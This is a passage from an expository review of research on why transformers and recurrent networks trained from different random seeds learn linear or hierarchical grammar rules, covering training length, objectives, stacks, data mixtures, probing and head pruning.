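The data on English questions clearly show the beginning of this pattern. All of Qin and colleagues' runs were at 0% when the loss levelled off, so the variance was zero. It grew as the runs began to rise at different times. Ahuja and colleagues' average of 76% and Murty and colleagues' average of 80% suggest that more than half of the runs had switched by the end, at least at the best depths. If so, the variance may already have passed its peak. But these averages are compatible with a standard deviation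 of about 40 points, so they do not show that results had become similar across seeds. On this task, seeds differed more after 300,000 steps than at an early stopping point.

Ahuja and colleagues also trained transformers on two other tasks, forming German questions and turning active English sentences into passive ones. After the usual delay, average generalization accuracy was close to 100% on both, so nearly every seed must have scored high. They suspect that German questions were easier because the German grammar in their data contains more clues to structure. However, each task had only five seeds, and even zero failures in five would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 45%.

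Real runs break the model's assumptions in two ways. Some have mixed scores, which make the variance smaller than p(1 − p), where p is now the mean score. If ten networks all score 50%, the variance between them is zero even though none has settled on a rule. Other runs switch back, so p can fall as well as rise.

### Slow runs, stuck runs and runs that switch back

A network that still follows the linear rule at step 300,000 may just be slow to switch, although seeds usually differ little in timing in ordinary grokking. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports tests of ten training configurations with five seeds each. In the median configuration, the standard deviation of the switching time was only 8% of its mean. If the average run switched at step 100,000, about two thirds of runs would switch between steps 92,000 and 108,000, assuming a bell-shaped distribution.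 The spread was largest, at 18%, for a configuration close to the boundary beyond which networks do not grok. In that configuration, whether a network switched within the limit of 150,000 steps could depend on chance.

If the grammar networks had such similar timing, nearly all of them would switch within a short period and the split would soon disappear, but it remained after 24 passes through the English question data. A closer parallel may be *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026), a study of models that learn to generate patterns obeying a parity rule (whether a count is odd or even). When the rule was near the limit of what the models could learn, one type of transformer began to learn it anywhere between about 2,000 and 20,000 steps, depending on the seed. With another type, two of three runs learned the rule at around 100,000 steps, while the third never reached 90% accuracy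 and memorized more of its training data instead. On an easier version of the rule, the runs switched at almost the same time. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that seeds matter most when a rule is barely learnable for a given network and training set.

Extending the illustration shows why the published runs cannot settle what would happen later. Assume that 80% of runs have switched by step 300,000:

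- **All remaining runs are slow:** If they keep switching at the same rate, a fifth of them will be left after another 300,000 steps. The switched share would be 96% at step 600,000 and more than 99% at step 900,000, and the split would nearly vanish.
- **The remaining runs are stuck:** The share stays at 80%, and more training changes nothing.
- **Runs switch in both directions:** Suppose that in each interval a linear run has a 4% chance of becoming hierarchical and a hierarchical run has a 1% chance of going back. The share then settles at 80%, because at that point equal numbers move each way (0.04 × 0.20 = 0.01 × 0.80). The split never disappears, although individual runs keep changing sides.

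In the case where networks switch between rules in both directions, every run would eventually cross the 80% threshold that Murty and colleagues used. Their measure would approach 100% even though a fifth of the networks still followed the linear rule at any given moment.

Some evidence suggests that the remaining runs are not all merely slow. Qin and colleagues observed swings in which high scores fell again, and on some of their altered training sets, some runs settled at 0% and stayed there until the end. To find out whether the remaining runs on the original questions are slow or stuck, researchers would have to train many seeds well beyond 300,000 steps and record the full curves. They would also have to keep the learning rate from falling to zero, because networks whose weights no longer change would look stuck even if they could still switch.

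## Changing the training objective or the architecture

Settings other than training length also affect which rule a network learns. Researchers have varied the architecture and the training objective, which specifies the predictions that count toward the loss. The choice of objective can determine whether networks trained from different seeds learn different rules.

### Which words count toward the loss

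Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives. One of their training examples consists of the statement "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait", a full stop, a marker that requests a question, and the question "does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" If each word, punctuation mark and marker counts as one token, the first 11 tokens are the input and the last 10 are the output.

| Objective | Network | What counts toward the loss |
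|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | decoder only | all 21 tokens |
| Sequence-to-sequence | encoder and decoder | the 10 tokens of the question |
| Prefix language modelling | decoder only | the 10 tokens of the question |
| Classification | one transformer with four possible answers | the choice between "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't" |
| Cloze completion | one transformer that fills gaps | three gaps in the question |

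In cloze completion, the network receives the statement and a question with gaps, such as "__ my walrus __ move the dogs that __ wait?" The correct answers are "does" for the first gap, nothing for the second and "do" for the third.

Only language modelling includes the 11 input tokens in the training loss, and this may matter most in the copying task, where subjects can have relative clauses. After "my walrus who doesn't sing", a language model has to predict "does" or "doesn't" rather than "do", because the subject is singular. A sequence-to-sequence network receives the full statement before it produces any output, so it can copy the auxiliary without identifying the noun it agrees with. Language modelling therefore gives a network extra training in tracking the subject across a clause.

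Ahuja and colleagues offer a more general hypothesis, that sentence structure may be the simpler way to predict all the words in a sequence, even if the linear rule is simpler for choosing one auxiliary. They tested this idea with a Bayesian comparison of grammars.

### Five objectives on five tasks

The five tasks were English questions, German questions, passive sentences, tense reinflection and a new task called simple agreement. In simple agreement, the network reads the beginning of a present-tense sentence, such as "my zebra by the yaks", and must give "swims" a higher probability than "swim". This task has no separate output sentence, so the sequence-to-sequence objective does not apply. Ahuja and colleagues also left out cloze completion for passives, because a passive differs from its active sentence in too many places.

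They trained five seeds per combination for 300,000 steps, or 200,000 for simple agreement, which has half as much data. Almost every combination reached close to 100% on the in-distribution test set. Only language modelling had high average generalization accuracy on all five tasks, though its seeds still disagreed on English questions, where its accuracy averaged 76%.

Prefix language modelling also had high accuracy on passives, and sequence-to-sequence training came close to language modelling on tense reinflection. In every other combination of objective and task without language modelling, no seed reached 100%.

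On tense reinflection, the sequence-to-sequence networks may only have learned to make the main verb agree with the first noun. To look for signs of this, Ahuja and colleagues, in the 2024 version of their paper, trained a simple classifier to identify grammatical categories, such as "singular noun", from the networks' internal states. The classifier was right 99% of the time for the language model but only 50% of the time for the sequence-to-sequence model. This suggests that the two networks reached similar scores in different ways.

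The classifiers may also have failed partly because they had never encountered statements with a relative clause on the subject. A network that outputs a single label cannot copy a sentence, so their training data contained no copying examples and no such statements. When Ahuja and colleagues removed the copying examples from language-model training, accuracy on English questions dropped sharply.

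### Other depths, heads and widths

To check whether the failed objectives would work in networks of a different size, Ahuja and colleagues varied one setting at a time on English questions. They tried 2 to 16 layers, 2 to 32 attention heads per layer, and widths (how many numbers the network stores for each token) from 64 to 1,024. None of the 15 configurations per objective matched the 76% of language modelling.

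Prefix language modelling with 12 layers came closest, averaging 60%. Three of its five seeds scored 100%, so the other two must have scored almost 0%. This is an unusually clean split, but five runs are too few to estimate reliably what share of seeds would fall on each side. The 60% is also the best result from many configurations, so it may be partly due to luck.

With the sequence-to-sequence, classification and cloze objectives, no run generalized perfectly in any configuration. If each configuration had five seeds, each objective had 75 runs, and zero successes in 75 runs puts the average success rate below about 4%. The checks did not cover other learning rates or optimizers (procedures for updating the weights to reduce the loss).

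The results of prefix language modelling depended on the type of attention used for the statement. Causal attention lets each word use information only from the words before it, while bidirectional attention also lets words in the statement use information from later ones. On German questions and passives, the causal version matched language modelling in some configurations, usually deeper ones, but the bidirectional version failed. Predicting the words of the statement is therefore not always necessary for learning the hierarchical rule.

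The loss alone cannot explain the sequence-to-sequence failures. Sequence-to-sequence training and prefix language modelling count the same ten tokens in the loss, yet only prefix language modelling ever produced perfect scores on English questions. The separate encoder, which normally uses bidirectional attention, may also contribute. Comparing language modelling with causal prefix language modelling, which differs only in its loss, shows that predicting the statement helps on English questions, at least at the usual depth of six layers. To isolate the encoder's role, researchers could train an encoder-decoder network with causal attention throughout and make it predict the statement as well.

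The objective also affects which rule recurrent networks learn. In the 2024 version of their paper, Ahuja and colleagues trained two-layer GRUs on English questions for 300,000 steps. The GRUs learned the hierarchical rule with language modelling but not with the sequence-to-sequence objective. The GRUs without attention that McCoy and colleagues trained in 2020 almost never chose the main auxiliary. These GRUs also had a sequence-to-sequence objective, so their failure does not show that GRUs need attention or built-in trees to learn the hierarchical rule.

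Another option is to add meaning to the training signal. Yedetore and Kim (2024) found that transformers trained on both form and meaning favoured the hierarchical rule more than those trained on form alone (*Semantic Training Signals Promote Hierarchical Syntactic Generalization in Transformers*).

### Why the transformers of 2021 learned the linear rule

Petty and Frank's transformers almost never chose the main auxiliary, whatever the seed. Murty and colleagues blamed early stopping and a poor choice of depth, while Ahuja and colleagues considered the training objective the likely reason. The experiments differed in many settings at once:

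| | Petty and Frank | Murty and colleagues | Ahuja and colleagues, sequence-to-sequence runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | sequence-to-sequence | language modelling | sequence-to-sequence |
| Layers | 3 | 2 to 10 | 6 in the encoder, 6 in the decoder |
| Width | 128 | 512 | 512 |
| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | Adam |
| Training length | up to 100 passes through the data, with early stopping | 300,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
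| English questions | nearly all linear | mostly hierarchical at the best depths | no seed at 100% |

Depth alone can't explain the result on questions. Murty and colleagues argued that networks with one to three layers are too shallow, but sequence-to-sequence networks failed at every depth from 2 to 16 layers in the later checks.

Early stopping alone doesn't explain it either. Sequence-to-sequence networks still failed after 300,000 steps, and language models can do much better than Petty and Frank's networks even when training stops early. Murty and colleagues' language models averaged somewhat under 40% on questions at the point where early stopping would have ended training. DuSell and Cotterell's standard five-layer transformers, trained as language models with early stopping, averaged 65%.

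Stopping training early can still hide the hierarchical rule in language models, as it would have in Qin and colleagues' runs. But Petty and Frank's networks probably would not have learned the rule with longer training, at least for questions. The best-supported explanation for this is the combination of the sequence-to-sequence loss and the separate encoder.

The agreement task does not fit this explanation. Petty and Frank's transformers followed the linear rule there too, but Ahuja and colleagues' sequence-to-sequence networks scored nearly as high as their language models. Even if Ahuja and colleagues' sequence-to-sequence networks only learned to agree with the first noun, Petty and Frank's networks could have learned the same shortcut and did not. Longer training, larger networks or a different optimizer may explain the difference. The training data may also have contributed, because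 Petty and Frank left out all present-tense examples with a phrase or clause attached to the subject. Repeating their experiment with one setting changed at a time would show which difference mattered.

### What a stack adds

The tree-structured model of 2020 favoured the hierarchical rule on both tasks, but it had to be given the correct tree for every sentence. DuSell and Cotterell tried weaker built-in help, a memory called a stack. A program can add an item to the top of a stack (push) or remove the top item (pop), so the last item in is the first out.

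This order suits nested sentences. In "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", a network could push information about "walrus", push information about the relative clause on top of it, and pop the clause when it ends. The information about "walrus" is then back on top when the network reaches the main auxiliary, "does". But the network doesn't have to use the stack this way, and it isn't given the clause boundaries.

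Because training works through small changes to the weights, the network needs a stack that changes gradually. In a superposition stack, the network assigns probabilities to pushing, popping and leaving the stack alone, and the result is a weighted average of the three outcomes. For the top of the stack:

new top = p(push) × new item + p(no change) × old top + p(pop) × item below the old top

A nondeterministic stack tracks many possible sequences of actions and gives each a weight, so the network doesn't have to commit to one way of grouping the words while it is still reading. The choice of action can also depend on what is on top of the stack.

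*Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks* (2018) reports that recurrent networks with stacks sometimes learned sensible ways to use them, but that more complex networks often used the stack as unstructured memory.

### Results with stacks

DuSell and Cotterell replaced the usual attention with a stack in one or two of a transformer's five layers. They tried two because one stack might not be enough both to analyse the statement and to build the question. They trained all their networks as language models. Each network had about 200,000 weights, roughly a ninetieth as many as Ahuja and colleagues' six-layer language models.

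For each design, they first trained ten networks with random batch sizes and learning rates for at most five passes through the data. They kept the settings with the lowest validation loss, which does not directly favour either rule. They then used those settings to train five new networks with early stopping, and averaged all five.

The scores measure how much probability a network gives to answers that match the hierarchical rule in the decisive word, such as the first word of a question. The table shows the average and standard deviation over five runs, in percent:

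| Task | No stack | One superposition stack | Two superposition stacks | One nondeterministic stack | Two nondeterministic stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | 65 ± 25 | 33 ± 21 | 70 ± 8 | 73 ± 15 | 86 ± 17 |
| English questions with "have" | 38 ± 18 | 67 ± 20 | 70 ± 15 | 52 ± 32 | 76 ± 13 |
| German questions | 87 ± 26 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 | 100 ± 0 | 98 ± 4 |
| Passives | 53 ± 34 | 57 ± 31 | 76 ± 37 | 61 ± 46 | 57 ± 38 |
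| Agreement with "do" | 15 ± 15 | 37 ± 10 | 13 ± 12 | 48 ± 15 | 17 ± 12 |
| Original agreement task | 9 ± 7 | 5 ± 3 | 6 ± 4 | 6 ± 7 | 10 ± 11 |

The average on English questions rose from 65% to 86% with two nondeterministic stacks, but this difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for complete questions. The transformer with one nondeterministic stack gave the correct full question an average probability of 32%, compared with 0.5% for the standard transformer, a difference of about 3.7 times its standard error.

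On agreement, every design still favored the linear rule. One version of the task uses the auxiliary "do" with every verb, so the network has fewer word forms to learn. One nondeterministic stack brought the average on that version to 48%, but no design exceeded about 10% on the original task. Stacks therefore did not produce the general bias toward sentence structure that the tree-structured model showed.

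Recurrent networks with stacks are hard to judge because they mostly failed the in-distribution test on English questions. DuSell and Cotterell suspect that the hidden state is too small to carry a whole statement to the output. They also found that an optimizer with weight decay generally weakened the preference for the hierarchical rule, although weight decay helps in ordinary grokking.

### Do stacks make seeds more alike?

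On English questions, the standard deviation of scores across runs fell from 25 points without a stack to 15 with one nondeterministic stack. On the version with "have", it rose from 18 to 32 with the same stack. Five runs give only a rough estimate of spread. If the scores followed a bell curve, an observed standard deviation of 15 would be compatible with a true value from about 9 to 43.

The spread shrank most on German questions, from 26 points to between 0 and 4, but the standard transformers were not split between the two rules on these questions. They gave the linear rule's first word an average probability of only 0.3%, so even the weakest run hardly ever followed that rule. Four runs at 100% and one at 34% would produce the reported average and standard deviation. If only one of the 25 runs in that row went wrong, it had a one-in-five chance of being one of the five without a stack.

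The results on passives are the clearest sign that seeds can still disagree. With one nondeterministic stack, the average was 61% and the standard deviation was 46 points, close to the maximum possible for that average, 49. Three runs near 100% and two near 0% would give almost the same figures. The linear rule's answer had an average probability of 38%, so the low-scoring runs probably followed that rule.

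DuSell and Cotterell do not report individual scores, so these reconstructions are only the simplest patterns that fit. Each design also had its own learning rate and batch size, which may explain some of the differences in spread.

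## Changing the training data

The experiments on training length, objectives and architectures mostly did not change the training sentences. In *Data Drives Unstable Hierarchical Generalization in LMs* (2025), the published version of *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin and colleagues changed the sentences while keeping the transformer and its settings fixed, usually training 50 seeds on each version of the data. The choice of sentences affected both which rule most seeds learned and how many seeds settled on a rule at all.

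### Which sentences lead to the hierarchical rule

Qin and colleagues changed only the copying task and left the question examples alone, because a question with a center-embedded subject would reveal which auxiliary moves. One training set had no copies, another had copies of right-branching statements only, and a third had copies of center-embedded statements only. Every network got all the in-distribution test questions right. Without center-embedded copies, none of the 50 seeds produced a network that learned the hierarchical rule. With only center-embedded copies, the networks strongly favoured that rule.

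Zero successes in 50 runs suggests a true success rate below about 6%. Networks failed even when their training data included right-branching sentences to copy, so practice at copying is not enough unless the sentences are of the right kind.

The likely reason is that center-embedded statements require a language model to track the subject across a clause. In right-branching statements, the main auxiliary comes right after the noun it agrees with, so that noun is enough to predict its form. Embedded clauses vary in length and wording, so a network that relies on short word sequences would need to learn a great many sequences, while grouping the clause with its noun works for every clause.

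Networks that failed to learn the hierarchical rule did not necessarily learn the linear one. With only right-branching copies, they scored about 25% on the withheld questions, as if guessing among the four auxiliaries. When 1% of the copies were center-embedded, the score fell to 0% in all runs, so these networks followed the linear rule. This fits McCoy and colleagues' concern that a network trained without center-embedded copies might fail only because that type of sentence is unfamiliar. The paper's summary, that networks without center-embedded sentences fall back on shortcuts, is therefore too simple for the question task.

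In the agreement task, Qin and colleagues varied the share of center-embedded sentences among the main training examples from 5% to 95%, keeping the total number constant. They also split the withheld sentences into right-branching ones, such as "the keys to the cabinet are here", and center-embedded ones, such as "the keys that unlock the cabinet are here". When 5% of the training sentences were center-embedded, most seeds scored below chance on the right-branching test sentences and around chance on the center-embedded ones. By 50%, most seeds succeeded on both.

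The paper is inconsistent about the center-embedded test sentences. It reports scores around chance on them, but an appendix states that networks always preferred the hierarchical rule, whatever the mixture. Also, if the subject is always the first noun in the new mixtures, as in the original data, some of the successful networks may have learned only to make the verb agree with the first noun.

Qin and colleagues varied the proportions of two types of relative clause, with 30 seeds per mixture. In "the keys that unlock the cabinet", the keys perform the clause's action, while in "the keys that the bear uses", the bear does. Both types were equally effective on questions. On agreement, accuracy rose with the share of clauses like "that unlock the cabinet", though networks trained mostly on the other type still preferred the hierarchical rule.

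### Evidence from other sentences

Training a network to copy statements changes how it forms questions, even though the copied statements contain no information about how to form them. Mulligan, Frank and Linzen (2021) had already tested a more direct kind of help in *Structure Here, Bias There*, where they trained GRUs with attention on two grammar tasks at once. The data for the target task were ambiguous, while the data for the other task showed which rule applied there. For instance, a network might learn questions from ambiguous examples and passives from examples that fit only the hierarchical rule.

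Training on some pairs of tasks made the networks more hierarchical on the target task, especially when the tasks shared operations, such as moving words to the front. But across the ten networks trained on each combination, the improvement was generally too small to make them follow the hierarchical rule consistently. These GRUs were also trained to copy the withheld sentence types. Qin and colleagues' transformers came closer to following the hierarchical rule with copies alone, perhaps partly because they were trained as language models, while the GRUs had a sequence-to-sequence objective.

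Qin and colleagues relate their result to the debate about the poverty of the stimulus. The linguist David Lightfoot argued in 1989 that children can learn a particular rule from simple examples if the rest of what they hear is rich enough. The transformers similarly learned about questions partly from more complex sentences that were not questions.

### The effect of 1%

About half of the copies in the original question data are center-embedded, so the networks that split between the two rules in earlier experiments had trained on a mixture. Qin and colleagues made five new mixtures to test the effect of the proportions. Each combined the same 50,000 questions with 50,000 copies, and the share of right-branching copies ranged from 0% to 99%. They created new statements by replacing the words in original statements while keeping the grammatical structure.

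Changing 1% of the copying examples (500 sentences, or 0.5% of all training examples) from center-embedded to right-branching sharply reduced generalization accuracy. A few sentences can therefore matter, but the reported scores are medians, so the odds of learning each rule may have changed less than it appears.

At the other end of the scale, the effect changes direction. Networks score about 25% with no center-embedded copies and 0% with 1%, while most score high with a large majority. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) describes a similar pattern in transformers trained on number sequences that follow two rules. A small amount of data from one rule could prevent a network from generalizing the other, while a larger amount could help it generalize from what would otherwise have been too few examples. The curves average only four seeds, but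 they suggest that the sensitivity is not limited to grammar.

### Measuring how much a run swings

To tell steady runs from swinging ones, Qin and colleagues calculated the total variation of each run, which is the average change in generalization accuracy from one checkpoint to the next, ignoring whether it went up or down:

total variation = (1/T) × Σ |accuracy at checkpoint t − accuracy at checkpoint t − 1|

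Here T is the number of changes, and the checkpoints are 2,000 steps apart. Two invented runs with six checkpoints each show how it works:

| Run | Accuracy at each checkpoint (%) | Changes (points) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0, 0, 40, 100, 100, 100 | 0 + 40 + 60 + 0 + 0 = 100 | 100/5 = 20 points |
| Swinging | 0, 70, 20, 90, 30, 60 | 70 + 50 + 70 + 60 + 30 = 280 | 280/5 = 56 points |

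A single rise from 0% to 100% adds 100 points to the sum, whether it is quick or slow. Averaged over the about 150 changes in a full run of 300,000 steps, that gives a total variation of only 0.7 points. The measure therefore doesn't count structural grokking as instability, as long as accuracy only goes up. It also doesn't distinguish early swings from late ones, so a run that settles after early swings can have the same total variation as one that starts swinging near the end.

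### The horseshoe plot

Qin and colleagues plotted each run as a dot, with total variation on the horizontal axis and final generalization accuracy on the vertical axis. The dots form a horseshoe lying on its side. The most stable runs, on the left, end at either 0% or 100% accuracy. Less stable runs, further right, end closer to the middle, where the two arms meet.

All five mixtures produced the same horseshoe shape, but the mixture affected how many runs fell in each part of it. When nearly all copies were center-embedded or nearly all were right-branching, more runs were stable, and they usually followed the rule that those sentences favour. More even mixtures produced more unstable runs, and the stable runs could end at either extreme. The agreement task gave a similar horseshoe for right-branching test sentences.

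Qin and colleagues conclude that a run becomes stable by committing to a rule. The plot alone can't establish this, because both axes summarize the same accuracy curve. Part of the plot's shape is also expected, since a run that keeps swinging between 20% and 80% will finish somewhere in that range. The gap on the left is more informative, because a network could stay at 50% throughout and have a total variation of zero, but none of the stable runs did this.

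The gap may depend on network size. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 seeds per condition on similar mixtures. When 90% of the copies were center-embedded, most of their six-layer networks reached 100% and some fell to 0%, but the three-layer networks clustered around 70%. Zhao and colleagues think the smaller networks lacked the capacity to learn either rule properly. Final scores don't show whether these networks were stable at 70% or still fluctuating.

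Zhao and colleagues also trained for 600,000 steps, twice as long as Qin and colleagues. Seeds still split between the rules when 10%, 90% or even 100% of the copies were center-embedded. This is some evidence that the runs still following the linear rule after 300,000 steps are not just slow. However, the learning rate declined in the longer runs too, which can make a slow network look stuck.

### How many sentence structures the copies contain

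"My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "your zebra eats some apples" share no words but have the same grammatical structure, which linguists draw as a syntax tree. Qin and colleagues defined the diversity of a training set as the number of different syntax trees in it. They made several training sets with 50,000 center-embedded copies each, varying only the number of different trees.

| Different trees among the copies | Training | Usual outcome |
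|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | stable | no commitment to a rule |
| 5 to 20 | unstable | scores swing, and seeds disagree |
| 50 or more | stable | commitment to the hierarchical rule |

Stability therefore does not always mean that a network has committed to a rule. It did for the mixtures used in the horseshoe plot, but those mixtures had the full variety of structures from the original data.

Qin and colleagues describe the outcome with fewer than five trees as memorization. To test this, they measured the tree-edit distance between each withheld sentence's tree and the nearest tree among the copies. This distance is the number of parts that have to be added, removed or relabelled to turn one tree into the other. After training with a single tree, networks applied the hierarchical rule to withheld sentences with that tree or a very similar one, but their accuracy on distant trees was about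 25%, the level of guessing. With five trees, accuracy no longer depended on the distance.

This memorization differs from that in ordinary grokking, where a network memorizes individual answers. These networks had copied statements with the familiar tree structure but had never seen a question formed from such a statement. They applied what they had learned from copying to forming questions, but only for statements with that structure.

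Diversity had a similar effect when the data favoured the linear rule. Right-branching statements in this grammar allow little variation in structure, so Qin and colleagues used 99% right-branching copies and varied the number of trees among the 1% that were center-embedded. Networks memorized with few trees, were unstable with an intermediate number, and committed to the linear rule with many. One possible explanation is that a network can treat a few center-embedded structures as special cases but needs a general rule for many, and at 1% these sentences are too rare to make that rule hierarchical.

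The thresholds of 5, 20 and 50 trees apply to one artificial language with about 70 words, and they probably depend on the grammar, network size and training length. Counting trees also gives a slight variation the same weight as a completely new structure, and results from a set with only one or two trees may depend on which trees it contains. Natural text has far more structures, and its center-embedded sentences also differ from other sentences in vocabulary, length and subject matter. In an artificial language, researchers can change the share of these sentences while keeping almost everything else the same, but this control makes it harder to know how much the results apply elsewhere. Qin and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to larger models or to models that learn many tasks.

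### Competition between parts of the data

Qin and colleagues explain structural grokking by competition between parts of the training data. Right-branching sentences favour the linear rule, and center-embedded ones favour the hierarchical rule. If the data contain only one of these sentence types, they argue, a network learns the corresponding rule directly. If both are present, training becomes unstable, and a network that began with the linear rule can later switch to the hierarchical one. They offer this as an alternative to Ahuja and colleagues' view that networks come to prefer the hierarchical rule because it is simpler.

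They extend the idea to ordinary grokking by treating memorization as another way to fit the data. A network can easily memorize a few structures but needs a general rule to fit many. At intermediate diversity, the two solutions compete. The instability at intermediate diversity supports this, as does the greater instability of mixtures in which both kinds of sentence are common.

The split that Zhao and colleagues found with 100% center-embedded copies is harder to explain. If the right-branching copies were the only source of competition, removing them should have made the seeds agree. Some competition may have remained, because half of the training examples are still questions, and none of those has a center-embedded subject. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the center-embedded copies may not have been diverse enough. Training on center-embedded copies with many more structures would help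 decide between these explanations.

Networks can also learn a structural rule late when no one has deliberately mixed two kinds of data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A network could classify the training strings correctly by checking either for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or for proper nesting, because every string satisfied both conditions or neither. The test strings had equal numbers but incorrect nesting, as in "())(". Networks that settled on the nesting rule often did so long after they had mastered the training task.

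This result does not refute the competition account, because some of the training strings may still have favoured one rule over the other. But the account would be easier to test if researchers could measure how strongly each example favours a rule before training a network on it. Competition can explain why a network might change rules, but not why networks trained on the original question data all start with the linear rule.

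### Why a particular seed goes one way

Qin and colleagues used the same settings and the same 50 seeds for their main comparisons, so differences in outcomes between training sets can be attributed to the sentences. The experiments therefore give good evidence that the data affect how often each outcome occurs. They can't explain why two networks trained on the same mixture from different seeds learn different rules, because the sentences are the same for both. The runs also varied the initial weights and the order of the examples together, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

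Li and colleagues separated the effects of initial weights and data order in the bracket task. For each of 18 configurations, they combined five sets of initial weights with three data orders. Changing either one alone could shift accuracy on the test strings by more than 90 percentage points, and the two had about the same influence overall. This agrees with Dodge and colleagues' findings for fine-tuned language models, but Li and colleagues trained their networks from scratch and used a test that could distinguish between two rules. Li and colleagues also studied 79 question-formation networks, trained with Qin and colleagues' procedure, which again formed a linear and a hierarchical cluster. Those runs varied weights and order together, so the two effects have yet to be separated in the grammar tasks.

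More training data does not necessarily lead runs with different seeds to learn the same rule. In the parity experiments of *The two clocks and the innovation window*, runs differed mainly in whether and when they learned the rule, while the early stage of training and the later memorization were fairly similar. Even with 65,536 training examples instead of 4,096, only one of three runs with one type of transformer learned the harder version of the rule.

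Qin and colleagues' runs could also help test the influence of initial weights without new training. A seed normally produces the same initial weights in the same architecture, even if the training sentences change. If the seeds that led to the hierarchical rule on one mixture were also more likely to lead to it on another, the initial weights would probably be part of the reason. If the results on the two mixtures were unrelated, the initial weights alone would be unlikely to determine which rule a model learns.

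## Looking inside the trained networks

Two networks that form different questions from the same statement may carry out different computations, or they may contain much the same computations and differ only in which one determines the output. Researchers can't tell which from accuracy scores, so they have examined the networks' internal states and switched off some of their parts.

### Information that linear networks contained

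To explain their 2018 results, McCoy and colleagues considered whether networks that learned a linear rule stored information about word order, while those that learned a hierarchical rule stored information about sentence structure. They looked for both kinds of information in the encoder's last hidden state, a list of 256 numbers.

For each of the 1,200 networks they trained three simple classifiers, called probes, to read one fact each from this list. Each probe computed a weighted sum of the 256 numbers for every possible answer and chose the answer with the highest sum. The table shows the correct answers for "his newt who can giggle could swim":

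| Target | Answer | Accuracy by chance | What the target depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main auxiliary | could | 25% | sentence structure |
| Fourth word | can | 4% | word order |
| Subject noun | newt | 4% | either, because it is always the second word |

Probes could identify the main auxiliary in GRUs without attention and in both kinds of LSTM, although nearly all of these networks moved the first auxiliary. Because the networks had the information that the hierarchical rule requires, McCoy and colleagues concluded that they had learned the task as moving the first auxiliary. The SRNs with attention were the only networks in which the probes barely beat chance.

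The GRU with attention was the only architecture that usually chose the main auxiliary. Probes found the main auxiliary in its last hidden state but, unlike in the other architectures, did poorly on the fourth word and the subject noun. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this architecture did better because it ignored information about word order. Attention complicates the comparison, because a decoder with attention can look up single words in earlier hidden states, so the last one need not store them. But LSTMs with attention can do the same, and their last hidden states still contained information about all three words. These comparisons are between architectures, so they don't explain why one LSTM with attention behaved so differently from most of the other 99.

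A successful probe shows that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers. Probes recovered syntactic information in 85% of the 147 studies that used them. Their success rate was about the same for all kinds of grammatical phenomena, even though the models handle some much better than others. Only 19% of the studies changed something inside a model to see how its behaviour changed.

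### A score for tree-like computation

Murty and colleagues measured how closely a tree-structured network could approximate what a transformer computes. In a strictly tree-structured network, the result for a phrase such as "the newt who sleeps" depends only on the words in that phrase. A transformer gets a high tree-structuredness score if, for some tree, its result for each phrase depends almost entirely on the words in that phrase. The method also finds the best-fitting tree, which the researchers compared with the correct parse.

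They calculated the score every 3,000 training steps for three network depths: the shallowest, the one that generalized best, and the deepest at which at least one run succeeded. The score rose during training at all three and was highest at the best depth. They also measured attention sparsity, which is high when attention concentrates on a few words. Attention sparsity and the size of the weights increased in all the networks, and neither could be used to tell which depth generalized best.

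The best-fitting trees were close to the correct parses in every network, including those that failed on the withheld sentences. The failing networks therefore grouped words much as the grammar does, but their computations followed these groupings less strictly than those of the successful networks. The 2018 probes also detected information about structure in networks whose answers did not reflect it.

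The evidence that the score predicts success is limited. If the score were unrelated to generalization, the best of the three depths would still have the highest score by chance a third of the time on one grammar task and a ninth of the time on both. The comparison is also between depths, and to explain differences between seeds, the score would have to distinguish runs that learned the hierarchical rule from runs of the same depth that learned the linear one.

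Ahuja and colleagues computed the same score for two kinds of network that had similar accuracy on the agreement task. The language model's score rose throughout training, while the sequence-to-sequence model's stayed low. This adds to their evidence that the sequence-to-sequence networks had only learned to agree with the first noun.

### Pruning toward a rule

Ahuja and colleagues went further and looked for parts of a network that follow one rule on their own. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which compute separate weighted averages over the words in parallel. The language models for English questions had six layers with eight heads each, or 48 heads in total. The researchers froze all the weights of a trained network and attached a gate to every head. They then trained only the gates, for 10,000 steps, to minimize:

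pruning loss = loss on chosen examples + 0.015 × number of open gates

The second term encourages the procedure to close every gate that isn't needed. Training by small adjustments can't directly optimize the number of open gates, because that number changes only in whole steps. The procedure therefore treats each gate as random and adjusts how likely it is to be open. At the end, every gate is fully open or fully closed, and a closed gate replaces its head's output with zeros. Pruning therefore selects a subset of the heads without changing any of the original weights.

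For the question task, the loss counted only the first word of the question. The researchers pruned toward three different targets. The table shows the results for a checkpoint from step 15,000, when the full network had a generalization accuracy of 30%:

| Examples used for pruning | What lowers the pruning loss | Generalization accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous training data | correct answers | 23% |
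| 100 examples from the generalization set | correct answers | 100% |
| Both | correct answers on the training data, wrong answers on the 100 examples | 0% |

Pruning on the training data removed about 80% of the heads without reducing in-distribution accuracy. The subnetwork in the last row also kept 100% in-distribution accuracy, so it behaved as the linear rule requires. Thus, on the withheld questions, one set of heads from the same trained network always chose the main auxiliary and another never did. Memorization is unlikely to explain the 100% generalization score, because the procedure set only 48 switches using 100 examples, and the generalization set has 10,000.

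### When the two subnetworks appear

Ahuja and colleagues repeated the pruning on checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps. They first found a linear subnetwork at about step 6,000 and a hierarchical one at about step 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%. This suggests that structural grokking happens when heads that can already apply the hierarchical rule gain more influence over the output.

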